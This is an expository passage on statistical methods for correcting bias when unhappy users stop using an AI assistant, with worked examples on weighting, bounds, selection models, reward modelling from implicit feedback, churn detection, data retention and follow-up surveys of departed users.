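The earlier example of a worse model winning its test can show how statistical corrections work. Of 1,000 users, 800 approved of the new model's answers 75% of the time, and the other 200 approved only 20% of the time. Because 150 of those 200 left without rating anything, the company observed 71.8% approval instead of the true 64%, and the new model beat the old one, which had 70% approval.

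### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to observed users who were less likely to stay. Suppose the company can identify the 200 badly served users from something it recorded about everyone at the start, such as the language they write in. Only 50 of them are left, so each had a 1/4 chance of staying, and the company counts each of the 50 four times. Their 10 approvals become 40. Adding the 600 approvals from the other users gives 640 out of 1,000, or 64%, which is the true rate.

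In symbols:

estimated mean = (1 / *N*) × (sum of *Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ over everyone observed)

Here *N* is the number of people who started, *Y*ᵢ is person *i*'s rating, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the company observes it. Someone with a 1/4 chance of being in the data is absent three times out of four and counts as four people the rest of the time, so on average they count once. The weighted result is therefore right on average if the probabilities are right. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the same argument for ratings in recommender systems.

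Weighting works only if the 50 people who stayed resemble the 150 who left, and they may have stayed because the new model hurt them less. If they approve 60% of the time, weighting gives (600 + 120) / 1,000, or 72%, and the new model still appears to beat the old one. But the true rate could be 64%, if the people who left would have approved only about 7% of the time. In that case, weighting removes only about a fifth of the error, since the company would have observed 74.1% without it.

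Weighted estimates also become unstable when few people remain. If only two of the 200 had stayed, each would count as 100 people, and a single changed rating would move the estimate by ten points. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) mentions both the need for accurate probabilities and the high variance, and lists capping the weights among the remedies. A cap makes the estimate steadier but restores some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 2, the original example gives 620/900, or 68.9%. If none of the 200 had stayed, the company would have no ratings from that group to weight.

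*An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt, 1998) shows that the probabilities can depend on earlier values of the thing the researcher wants to measure. For an assistant, these might be a user's ratings in the first week. If people who gave many early thumbs-downs were more likely to leave, the company can give extra weight to similar people who stayed. But earlier values cannot predict a shock that comes at the same time as the departure, such as a sudden fall in earnings just as someone drops out of an income survey, or Ines's visit to the pharmacist.

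### A panel that lost half its members

Fitzgerald and colleagues studied attrition in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began annual interviews with about 4,800 American families in 1968. After one year, 12% of the original 18,191 people were no longer in the study. By 1989, 51% were gone, or about 44% after allowing for deaths.

Among male heads of household aged 25 to 64, those who later left had lower earnings and less education than those who stayed. They had earned about $17,000 in the first year (in 1982 dollars), compared with $21,300 for those who stayed. About 53% of those who left had less than twelve years of education, compared with 32% of those who stayed.

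The researchers compared the panel with the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that doesn't follow the same people for decades. By 1989, men in the panel earned only about $500 more on average, a much smaller gap than one would expect. Weighting for attrition contributed little to this agreement, since it lowered the panel's average by just $164, from $23,645 to $23,481.

The bias seems to have been so small for two reasons. The recorded characteristics explained very little of who left (no more than about 7% by the researchers' measure), so most departures were close to random. The differences also shrank over time. Among men aged 25 to 40 in 1968, 95% of those who would stay in the panel were married, compared with 83% of men in the government survey. By 1989 the figures were 86% and 80%.

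This is good news for income surveys, but I would be careless to lean on it for assistants.

People rarely quit an income survey because their income is low, whereas users may well quit an assistant because its answers are bad. The panel's averages were about right, but it probably understated how often disruptions happen, because men with unstable earnings, a recent divorce or a recent move were more likely to leave. A company could similarly have an accurate average approval rate but too few records of bad experiences.

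The response rate is a poor guide to the size of the error. In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 959 estimates from 59 surveys with known true values. The National Academies summarise the result as very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. This fits the covariance identity, since the link between responding and the answer can differ between questions in the same survey. *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (Wagner, 2017) describes a re-analysis that gave each of the 59 surveys one combined bias score. Its results depended somewhat on how the researchers built the score.

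### Best and worst cases

A company can calculate the lowest and highest possible approval rates without assuming anything about the 150 people who left. It has 610 approvals from 850 people. If all 150 would have disapproved, the true rate is 610/1,000, or 61%. If all of them would have approved, it is 760/1,000, or 76%. The old model's 70% falls between these bounds, so the company can't tell from the ratings alone which model is better.

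If a share *r* of users respond and a share *m* of those approve, the bounds are

lowest = *r* × *m*, highest = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*)

Without assumptions about the missing users, the gap between the lowest and highest possible approval rates always equals the share of users who are missing. If only 50 of 1,000 users (5%) rate an assistant and 36 of them (72%) approve, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 3.6%, if all the missing users disapprove, to 98.6%, if they all approve. The range would be just as wide with 50,000 ratings from a million users, because 95% of users would still be missing.

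Assumptions can narrow the range. If the people who left were no happier than the average person who stayed, the upper bound in the original example falls from 76% to 71.8%, and the comparison is still undecided. If they were no happier than the 50 badly served users who stayed, who approve 20% of the time, the bound falls to 64%, and the new model comes out worse. The second assumption seems reasonable, but if those 50 users approve 60% of the time instead, the upper bound is 72% and the comparison is undecided again.

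### When two versions lose different shares of users

In an A/B test, each version loses different users. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) presents a way to compare two randomly assigned groups that lose different shares of people. The method assumes that anyone who stays in the group with heavier losses would also have stayed in the other group.

Suppose the company tests both models at once on 1,000 users each. The old model loses 50 people, and 665 of the other 950 (70%) approve. The new one loses 150, and 610 of the other 850 (71.8%) approve. Under Lee's assumption, 850 of the old model's 950 remaining users would have stayed with either model, and the other 100 would have left if they had been given the new one. The company can't tell who those 100 are, so it tries both extremes:

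1. If all 100 disapproved of the old model, removing them raises its approval to 665/850, or 78.2%. The new model is then 6.5 points worse.
2. If all 100 approved, removing them lowers its approval to 565/850, or 66.5%. The new model is then 5.3 points better.

Best and worst cases for all the missing users would give a wider range, from 10.5 points worse to 9.5 points better.

Lee used the method to study whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and four years after random assignment about 61% of the programme group had one, compared with 57% of the control group. Lee therefore dropped 6.8% of the wage observations in the programme group, first the lowest and then the highest. The estimated effect lay between −1.9% and +9.3%. Filling in every missing wage with the highest or lowest plausible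 value gave a much wider range, from about −75% to +80%.

At 90 weeks, the trimmed range was only 4.2% to 4.3%, even though wages were missing for 54% of people. The two groups had almost the same employment rate, so very few people had to be trimmed. This makes the method attractive for products that lose many users, but at similar rates under every version.

However, this approach estimates the effect only for people who would stay with either version. It gives no estimate for the users whom the new model drove away, who are the ones a company has most reason to worry about.

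The assumption can also fail if, as in Ma's model, a new version drives away some users while keeping others who would otherwise have left. The two versions could then lose equal shares of users, and Lee's method would trim nobody even though the people remaining in the two groups were different. As a partial check, Lee suggests comparing what the remaining people in each group were like before the experiment. A variant of the method drops the assumption, but it works only if the response rates in the two groups add up to more than 100%, which rules it out for most ratings of assistants.

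### Selection models and random reminders

Selection models aim for a single corrected figure by describing people's opinions and their decision to respond together. The economist James Heckman set out the standard version in the 1970s, and Jerry Hausman and David Wise applied the idea to attrition in 1979. For an assistant, it might look like this:

opinion = (effect of *X*) + *U*

willingness to respond = (effect of *X*) + (effect of *Z*) + *V*

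*X* is what the company has recorded about the user, and *U* and *V* stand for everything it hasn't recorded. The company learns the user's opinion only if their willingness to respond is above zero. If an unrecorded bad experience lowers both *U* and *V*, the people who respond have a higher average *U* than users as a whole, and the difference is the bias.

To estimate that bias, the company needs *Z*, a variable that affects whether users respond but is unrelated to their opinion. Without *Z*, it has to rely on assumptions about the shape of the distributions to tell whether one group approves less because the assistant serves it worse or because the responses come from a less satisfied part of that group. Most candidates for *Z* fail. For example, the number of feedback requests a user sees is unsuitable because frequent users see more requests and also tend to like the product. Reminders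 sent to a random half of users should work, as long as they don't change anyone's opinion.

Suppose a company surveys 2,000 users in this way:

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses | 400 | 600 |
| Approvals | 280 (70%) | 390 (65%) |

The reminder brought in 200 more responses and 110 more approvals, so people who respond only when reminded approve about 55% of the time. They are less satisfied than people who respond without a reminder, and this conclusion requires no assumption about those who stay silent.

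Correcting the average also requires an assumption about the 400 people who ignored the reminder, and the survey results are consistent with at least two. If approval keeps falling at the same rate as people become more reluctant to respond, these 400 would approve 40% of the time, and the overall rate would be 55%. If they resemble the people who needed a reminder, the overall rate would be 61%.

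Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no usable *Z* in the income panel because staff had chosen interviewers and the number of callbacks based on respondents' characteristics, and payments to participants had changed only with inflation. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data* (2024) shows that repeated requests can serve as *Z* even if the total number each person receives isn't random, as long as researchers record every request and response over time. Companies could easily keep such a record for rating requests.

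Some models of panel attrition do not need *Z* because they divide unrecorded influences into lasting traits and temporary events. If only lasting traits affect who leaves, researchers can remove the bias by studying changes within each person instead of levels. That might help with users who are habitually critical and impatient, but it would not help with Ines, who left because of a single event.

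*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) put many of these methods to an unusually hard test. Norway's statistical agency had surveyed a random sample of adults about their work during the 2020 lockdown, randomly varying the payment for taking part. The researchers could link the survey to government records, so they knew how the people who didn't respond were faring.

Adjusting for many characteristics did little to reduce the differences between participants and nonparticipants, and some widely used weighting methods made the bias worse. Methods that allow for unrecorded differences produced bounds or estimates that were either very wide or far from the truth. Even assumptions that seemed weak sometimes led to badly wrong conclusions.

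Payments and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Some people had declined the invitation because the payment was too low, and others had never seen it. Higher payments raised the response rate but brought in people who were even less like the remaining nonparticipants, so the bias grew. A calculation that ranks everyone on a single scale of reluctance, like the one above, doesn't work here. Dutz and colleagues built a model that included both kinds of nonparticipant, and its results were narrower and closer to the truth.

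Departed users probably also include both people who refuse a request for feedback and people who never see it. One may read a company's email and delete it in anger, while another has uninstalled the app.

### Recommender systems and reward models

Engineers who build recommender systems face a similar problem, since people mostly rate songs or films they chose themselves. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) addresses this with inverse probability weighting. The system estimates the chance that each user would rate each item, and during training it gives more weight to errors on items the user was unlikely to rate. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) explains that the same weights can correct both the training and the evaluation of a recommender.

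To test a correction, researchers need ratings of items that users did not choose themselves. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes how Yahoo's internet radio service collected such ratings in 2006 by asking listeners to rate randomly chosen songs. The public version of the data, used in *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), has about 300,000 ordinary ratings by 15,400 users of 1,000 songs, so nearly 98% of the possible ratings are missing. For 5,400 of the users, it also has ratings of ten randomly chosen songs each. Researchers can train a system on the ordinary ratings and test it on the ratings of randomly chosen songs.

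The listeners joined the study by clicking a link in the music player, and all 5,400 had already rated at least ten songs. Their ratings of randomly chosen songs therefore help correct for which songs people choose to rate, but not for the absence of listeners who had already given up on the service.

The closest equivalent for assistants is ImplicitRM, a method from *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that trains a reward model on actions such as copying an answer. A user who copies an answer presumably likes it, but a user who doesn't may dislike it or may have no reason to copy it. People often copy useful factual answers but rarely copy replies in casual conversation, even ones they enjoy.

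ImplicitRM sorts answers into four groups:

| | User would act on a good answer | User would not act either way |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| User dislikes the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

One small neural network estimates the chance *s* that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the chance *a* that the user is the sort to act. If nobody copies an answer, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

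*s*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *sa*)

Suppose *s* is 60%. In casual conversation, where *a* might be 10%, an answer that nobody copied still has a 57% chance of being good, so the missing reaction is almost no evidence that the answer was bad. For a factual question with *a* at 90%, the chance drops to 13%. ImplicitRM trains the first network on these probabilities instead of counting every uncopied answer as bad, then updates both networks and repeats.

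Wang, Yang and colleagues tested it on three collections of answers with known ratings, from which they hid most of the information to imitate implicit feedback. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each method explained, where 1 would be perfect:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every missing reaction as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
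| Inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. The researchers explain that it still treats missing reactions as negative, and weighting cannot correct a wrong label. ImplicitRM also helped when they used the reward models to train assistants. One model scored 0.93 on a safety test with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.84 with a reward model that counted every missing reaction as negative.

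These results come from simulated reactions, and the method's guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are correct. Correct estimates are hard to get from reactions alone. If users copy 6% of a certain type of answer, they might like 60% of those answers and copy 10% of the ones they like, or they might like 10% and copy 60% of those. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires other information. Reactions in real products, such as the hearts at Meta, can also be much rarer than in the simulations, where users reacted to at least 10% of the answers they liked.

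ImplicitRM deals with nonresponse but largely cannot correct for attrition. It can reinterpret a missing reaction to an answer that a user received, but users who have left receive no more answers. It also assumes that a positive reaction always means a good answer. If Ines had copied the wrong advice about her cold remedy into her notes, the method would have treated that advice as certainly good.

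### How different the leavers would have to be

Every correction relies on assumptions, so a company can instead calculate how different the missing users would have to be to change its decision. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Kireyev's check for hidden factors in the study of refusals is an example.

In the original example, the new model has 610 approvals and needs more than 700 to beat the old one, so it is better only if more than 90 of the 150 people who left (60%) would have approved. Of the people who stayed, 71.8% approved, so the lead disappears if the approval rate among those who left is about 12 points lower.

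In general, the gap that would erase a lead is

(observed approval − approval to beat) / (share of users missing)

| Observed approval | Share of users missing | Gap that would erase a lead over 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 71.8% | 15% | 12 points |
| 72% | 95% | 2 points |
| 80% | 50% | 20 points |
| 80% | 5% | 200 points, which is impossible |

The company still has to judge whether such a gap is plausible, and evidence from elsewhere can help. In Airbnb's coupon experiment, the share of five-star reviews was 14 points lower among reviews that guests wrote only because of the coupon than among those written without it. A gap that large would reverse the decision in the first row. The 50 badly served users who stayed approve only 20% of the time, which is another strong reason to doubt the new model. If they approved 60% of the time, the company could start from the weighted estimate of 72%. The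 approval rate among people who left would then have to be about 13 points lower than among those 50 to reverse the decision.

When a harm is rare, a few missing users can change the decision about a model. Suppose a company will withdraw a model if at least 1% of users receive advice that injures them, and it finds 5 cases among the 850 users who remain, or 0.6%. Another 5 cases among the 150 who left would bring the total to 10 in 1,000, which meets the threshold. The injury rate among those who left would then be 3.3%, nearly six times the rate among those who stayed. That difference would be surprising if users left for unrelated reasons, but not if some left because they were injured. The company can narrow the uncertainty only by getting answers from some of the users who left.

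## Collecting evidence from people who have left

Most people who leave an assistant just stop opening it, so a company that wants to survey them first has to work out who has left. This group can be large. In October 2005, eBay had 168 million registered customers but counted only 68 million as active.

### Telling a departed user from a quiet one

The simplest rule treats a user as gone after a fixed period of silence. That period was 10 days in the study of the Taiwanese bank's chatbot and 30 in the study of the music platform. Any single cut-off will be wrong for many people. Ten days of silence suggests that someone who used to write every morning has left, but it is normal for someone who only wants help with a tax return each spring.

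Marketing researchers have a better method, known as "buy till you die" models. Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo published the original in 1987, for businesses whose customers never formally cancel. Fader, Hardie and Lee (2003), in *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way*, made it much easier to compute. With visits to an assistant in place of purchases, their version assumes that:

1. An active user visits at random moments, at a steady average rate.
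2. After each visit, there is some chance that the user leaves for good.
3. The visiting rate and the chance of leaving both vary between users, independently of each other.

A silent user has either left after the last visit or is still active and hasn't needed anything since. If *v* is the user's average number of visits per day, *d* is the chance of leaving after a visit, and *s* is the number of days of silence, then

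chance that the user is still active = (1 − *d*)*e*^(−*vs*) / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*^(−*vs*))

Suppose the chance of leaving after any visit is 2%:

| Days of silence | Someone who visited daily | Someone who visited every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% still active | 97% still active |
| 10 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 30 | Practically 0% | 71% |
| 60 | Practically 0% | 11% |

A company doesn't know *v* and *d* for each person, so the model estimates how they vary across all customers, using only the number of purchases each customer made and the date of the last one. Fader and colleagues simulated 81 markets using the 1987 model and fitted their own version to the first year of each. Their version's sales forecasts for the second year were off by 2.7% on average and 7% at worst. However, these forecasts were of total sales, which can be accurate even if the model is wrong about many individuals.

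The simpler version assumes that nobody leaves before their first repeat purchase, so it counts a person who tried a product once and never came back as still active, however long ago that was. If the conversation about the cold remedy had been Ines's first, this model would never have counted her as gone. The 1987 version allows for people leaving at any time, so it is the safer choice for a product that many people try once. Both versions also assume steady habits, so they would probably count a daily user who goes on holiday for two weeks as gone.

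More direct signs of departure are incomplete. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, closing an account doesn't cancel a subscription bought through Apple or Google, so a person can go on paying after leaving. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, and someone who closes an account can open a new one with the same email address after 30 days and could then look like a newcomer. A company can catch many of these mistakes by asking at the start of its survey whether the person still uses the product.

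### What companies keep

The company may still hold a departed user's old conversations, depending on its rules and what the user did before leaving. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describe many of these rules for personal accounts. The table also draws on the companies' other help pages.

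| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops without deleting anything | Saved chats stay in the account | De-identified copies can stay in training data for up to five years, if the user allowed training | Google deletes saved chats after 18 months, unless the user changes the period |
| Deletes a chat | OpenAI erases it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat or needs it for security or legal reasons | Anthropic erases it from storage within 30 days and does not train future models on it | Google keeps any copy that human reviewers have seen for up to three years |
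| Closes the account | OpenAI erases the data within 30 days, with limited legal exceptions | The retention page has no separate rule | Google erases some usage data that it otherwise keeps, such as how often the person used Gemini |
| Turns off training | OpenAI does not train on new chats | Anthropic does not train future models on old or new chats | Google does not train on future chats |

There are exceptions for feedback. If a Gemini user sends feedback after turning off the setting that saves chats, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats and can keep the reviewed material for up to three years. Anthropic keeps rated conversations too, but it does not combine them with the user's other conversations. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for breaking its rules, it can also keep the chat for two years and the associated safety scores for seven.

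*Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) confirms that Google's 18-month default still applied in November 2026. It adds that Google has not explained what happens to chats already saved when a user turns the setting off.

Under these rules, chats from some departed users are more likely to survive than chats from others. Suppose 40 of 100 people leave angry and 60 drift away. If 30 of the angry users and 6 of the others delete their chats before leaving, the company has chats from 64 people. Of these, 10 were angry, so the angry share has fallen from 40% to 16%. People are entitled to delete their chats, and a company should not try to get around that. It also should not treat the remaining chats as a fair sample of everyone who left.

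De-identification also hides which chats came from people who have left. To study departures, a company would have to attach a label, such as "did not return within 60 days", before removing the link between chats and users. This would require keeping the chats identifiable for those 60 days.

A company can keep data without training on it. When a court order in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted, OpenAI told customers that the order did not change its training policies.

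### A group removed all at once

Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On December 2, the company announced a buyer for its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adult users' accounts and chat histories would move to the buyer, but the accounts of users under 18 and any associated data would not. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

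Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, puts the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The buyer's data would be missing about a tenth of these accounts. If 3% of the minors and 1% of the adults had conversations about harming themselves, the rate across all users would be 1.2%, but the buyer would find 1%.

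Weighting cannot correct for the seller's removal of minors' records, because there would be none left to weight. The buyer also could not contact these minors, because it would not have their accounts. Minors who gave a false age would still be in the data, mislabelled as adults. The removal differs from attrition because many of these young people may never have chosen to leave.

There are strong reasons for leaving the minors out. A coalition of 42 attorneys general had asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations from any deal. Many of the states and the US Trustee, who oversees bankruptcy cases, had earlier asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

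However, the buyer also gets the company's AI models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should first establish how Character.AI built these models, since it may have had no right to some of the data. If minors' chats helped train them, the buyer will own models shaped by people whose records it cannot examine. Character.AI could preserve some evidence without handing over any chats, for example by publishing how often its systems flagged conversations in each age group.

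### Following up a random sample

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to deal with people who don't return a questionnaire. As *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* explains, researchers draw a random subsample of those people and try much harder to get answers from them. Each person in the subsample then represents several who were not in it.

In the example with 1,000 users, 610 of the 850 who stayed approved of the new model's answers, and 150 people left without rating anything. Suppose the company picks 30 of the 150 at random, reaches all of them, and finds that 6 approve. Each of the 30 represents five of the people who left, so the 6 approvals count as 30. The estimated approval rate is (610 + 30) / 1,000, or 64%, which is the true rate.

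Inverse probability weighting gave the same answer earlier, but only by assuming that the badly served users who stayed resembled those who left. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow-up* points out that researchers cannot test that assumption using respondents' data alone, but here the company has asked the people who left.

The follow-up adds some uncertainty, because another 30 people would have given slightly different answers. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, explains how to calculate it. In the example, the squared standard error is

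*n*₁*s*₁² / *n*² + *n*₀²*s*₀² / (*n*²*m*) + *n*₁*n*₀(*y*₁ − *y*₀)² / *n*³

Here *n* is the number of people who started, *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers who stayed and left, and *m* is the number of leavers who answer. *y*₁ and *y*₀ are the approval rates of the two groups, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the standard deviations. The three terms account for random variation in the ratings of those who stayed, in which leavers the company picks, and in how many people leave.

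| Leavers who answer (20% of them approve) | Estimated approval | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 64% | 4.7 points |
| 30 | 64% | 3.5 points |
| All 150 | 64% | 3.0 points |

Without a follow-up, the company would estimate the true rate at between about 69% and 75%, a range that looks precise but doesn't include the right answer. With 30 follow-up answers, the range is about 60% to 68%, which is below the old model's 70%. Contacting all 150 people would cost five times as much as contacting 30 and would barely narrow the range.

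A follow-up can also make an estimate worse. If leavers and stayers give the same answers, there is no bias to remove and the follow-up only adds noise. In this example, a follow-up of 30 people reduces the total error if the two groups' approval rates differ by more than about six points. The actual difference is 52 points, but the company can't know that before it does the follow-up.

Small samples are much less useful for rare harms. In the earlier example, 5 of the 150 people who left had been injured, and a random sample of 30 would miss all five about a third of the time. A large company loses enough users to interview thousands of them, so for many harms the sample size depends mainly on money.

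### Leavers who still do not answer

Some of the 30 will ignore every message. Suppose 20 answer, and 4 of them approve. If the 10 who didn't answer would all have disapproved, 4 of the 30 approve and the overall estimate is 63%. If those 10 would all have approved, 14 of the 30 approve and the estimate is 68%.

The gap has shrunk from 15 points to five because the follow-up left only a third of the 15% unknown. Even in the most favourable case, the new model stays below 70%, although sampling error adds nearly four points at each end, so the company could not be quite certain. An imperfect follow-up can therefore be very useful, provided the company picks people at random and reports how many did not answer. A link that anyone can click would not have this advantage, because respondents would select themselves.

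National statistical agencies already follow up with only a subsample of the people who haven't answered. According to the research organisation NORC, the US Census Bureau does this for the American Community Survey after first trying post and telephone. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two of its rounds.

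### Getting people to reply

No AI company appears to have published the response rate of a survey of people who quit its assistant. The best evidence on what persuades reluctant people to respond comes from a survey of nurses. Smith's team mailed questionnaires to about 165,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania, but only 27% replied in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The team then took a random sample of 1,300 nurses who hadn't replied, offered them money and sent them a shorter questionnaire, and 91% replied. Smith attributes the higher response rate mostly to the shorter questionnaire.

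A company should not expect a 91% response rate from people who have deleted its app. Nurses have a professional interest in a study of their working conditions, while departed users may have no interest in improving a product. But a company can easily copy the short survey and the cash payment. Airbnb's coupon for a future stay, by contrast, was useful only to customers who returned.

The late replies were unlike the early ones in some respects and almost identical in others:

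| | California, first replies | California, follow-up | Pennsylvania, first replies | Pennsylvania, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are men | 6.0% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| Job satisfaction (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Burned out by work (1 is never, 7 is most often) | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.24 | 3.37 |
| Rating of the hospital (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

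The early replies had negligible bias on the hospital ratings, which were a main purpose of the study. The follow-up made the total error on that question more than four times as large, although it stayed tiny. On burnout, the early replies were slightly biased in Pennsylvania and not at all in California. A company that looked only at the first row might miss this and conclude that the nurses who hadn't replied early were a different population and that the early replies were badly biased.

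So late responders are not a general guide to people who never respond, and a company would have to check each question separately. The Norwegian lockdown survey is also a reason for caution, because higher payments brought in people who were even less like the remaining nonparticipants. The nurses' hospital ratings are an encouraging precedent for an assistant only if people leave for reasons unrelated to its answers.

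Timing is difficult too. If a company asks after a week of inactivity, it will reach many people who haven't left. If it waits six months, people will have forgotten details, and it may be unable to contact those who closed their accounts. ChatGPT users who close an account on the website have to type their email address and the word "DELETE" to confirm. An optional question at that point would reach people while they still remember their reasons, but only those who close an account, and they are probably angrier or more concerned about privacy than people who just stop using the product.

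A good survey would also cover what happened after the last conversation. Ines would have said that evening that she liked the answer, but asking her a few days later whether the advice turned out to be right would have caught the problem.

### Panels that start before people use the product

A company can avoid searching for leavers by recruiting people before they become users. It takes a random sample of adults, asks them about their health, work and use of technology, and questions them every month for a year or two. Some will start using an assistant, and some of those will stop. The researchers continue to interview everyone, so the data still include people who have stopped using the assistant.

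If Ines had been in such a panel, she could have reported the wrong advice, the bad night and the pharmacist, in that order. A panel also includes people who switched to a rival and people who stopped using assistants, two groups that a company cannot distinguish using only its own records.

A panel's small size limits what it can show. Suppose a panel has 10,000 members, 3,000 of them use a particular assistant, and 1% of those users receive advice that injures them during the year. That gives 30 cases, enough to learn what tends to go wrong but not to compare two versions of a model. Repeated questions may also change people's behaviour, because someone who has to report an assistant's mistakes every month may start checking its answers.

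Panels also lose members, as the American income study lost half of its members. One remedy is a refreshment sample, a new random sample drawn later from the same population. Suppose 600 of 1,000 panel members still answer after a year, and 10% of them say an assistant has given them harmful advice. In a new random sample of adults, 14% say the same. If the new sample is accurate, the rate among the 400 who dropped out must be 20%, because 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

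The company must draw the refreshment sample from the original population. If it tops up the panel with current users, it adds more people who stayed, and the figures will look reassuringly stable. The response rate also limits how good the sample can be. The sample shows how people are doing now, but not what happened to each person who dropped out.

### Paying people to stop

People who leave by choice differ from those who stay, so comparing the two groups does not show how the product affected either. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who stops using the product.

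Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this for Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited 2,743 users and asked how much money each would want to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 61% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a random subset of this group to deactivate and compared them with the rest of the group.

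Deactivating Facebook freed up about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news. Their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations on average, even though many had wanted a substantial payment to deactivate. After the experiment, they used Facebook's mobile app 23% less than the comparison group did.

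A similar experiment with an assistant could study the most confusing users in a company's data, those who are worse off but return every day. If the people paid to stop slept better or felt less lonely than those who carried on, the company would know that its return rate was partly measuring harmful use. The researchers would have to pay people to give up every assistant, since otherwise many would switch to another one.

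A paid-break study leaves out people who have already quit. The Facebook study also left out the 39% who wanted $102 or more, presumably including some of the most attached users. An average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. A paid-break study can therefore supplement a survey of people who have left, but it cannot replace one.

### Tests built from last conversations

A company can learn something from departed users without contacting them. Before releasing a model, it runs the model on a test set, a fixed collection of prompts often taken from real conversations. tianpan.co's *Eval Selection Bias*, a 2026 blog post for software engineers, argues that these sets gradually fill with prompts from people who put up with the product's faults. Long-term users also learn to phrase requests in ways the assistant can handle, which makes their prompts easier, so scores can rise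 even as more new users leave.

The post proposes drawing test prompts from four groups:

| Group | Which conversations go into the test set |
|---|---|
| One-time users | Their only session |
| Users who tapered off over several weeks | Their last three to five sessions |
| Active users | Ordinary traffic, limited so that it does not dominate |
| A protected sample of newcomers | Their conversations, whether or not they stay |

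This idea is plausible, but the post reports no test of it. The post also gives no data to support its claim that the bias "compounds geometrically" with each update of the test set.

A user's last conversation may have gone well, since people also leave because they finished a visa application, lost their phone, or objected to the price. To find out whether bad answers contribute to departures, a company could have experts check a random sample of last conversations and a matched sample of conversations after which the user came back. If the experts found serious errors in 12% of the last conversations and 8% of the others, errors would be a likely reason for some departures. If the rates were equal, the company should look for other causes.

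The experts would need to check the facts themselves, since a language model might make the same mistakes as the assistant. Human checking is expensive, but unlike user feedback, it can find errors that the user never noticed.

The protected sample of newcomers is the soundest part of the proposal, provided the company picks it at random. It includes future leavers in their true proportion, so the company can use it to measure how often the assistant fails the people who try it. The other groups are useful for finding failures, but to get an overall failure rate, the company would have to weight each group by its real share of users. None of the four groups can include people who deleted their chats or did not allow the company to use those chats.

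### Complaint files, lawsuits and support groups

Some people who leave without telling the company complain to a consumer regulator, join a support group or go to court. Relatives can do this too, which matters because a user who has died cannot answer a survey.

In late 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. She accused the platform of sexually and emotionally abusing her son and causing his death. More families then sued, and Dupré (2026) reports in Futurism that the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed sum, so a court will not decide whether those accusations were true. But the lawsuits drew public attention to how emotionally involved some young users had become, which an average rating would not have revealed.

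Outside records are poor evidence about how common a harm is. Suppose a regulator receives 200 complaints about an assistant. The number of people harmed would be 2,000 if one in ten complained, but two million if one in 10,000 did. A news story can also double the number of complaints in a week even if the assistant has not changed.

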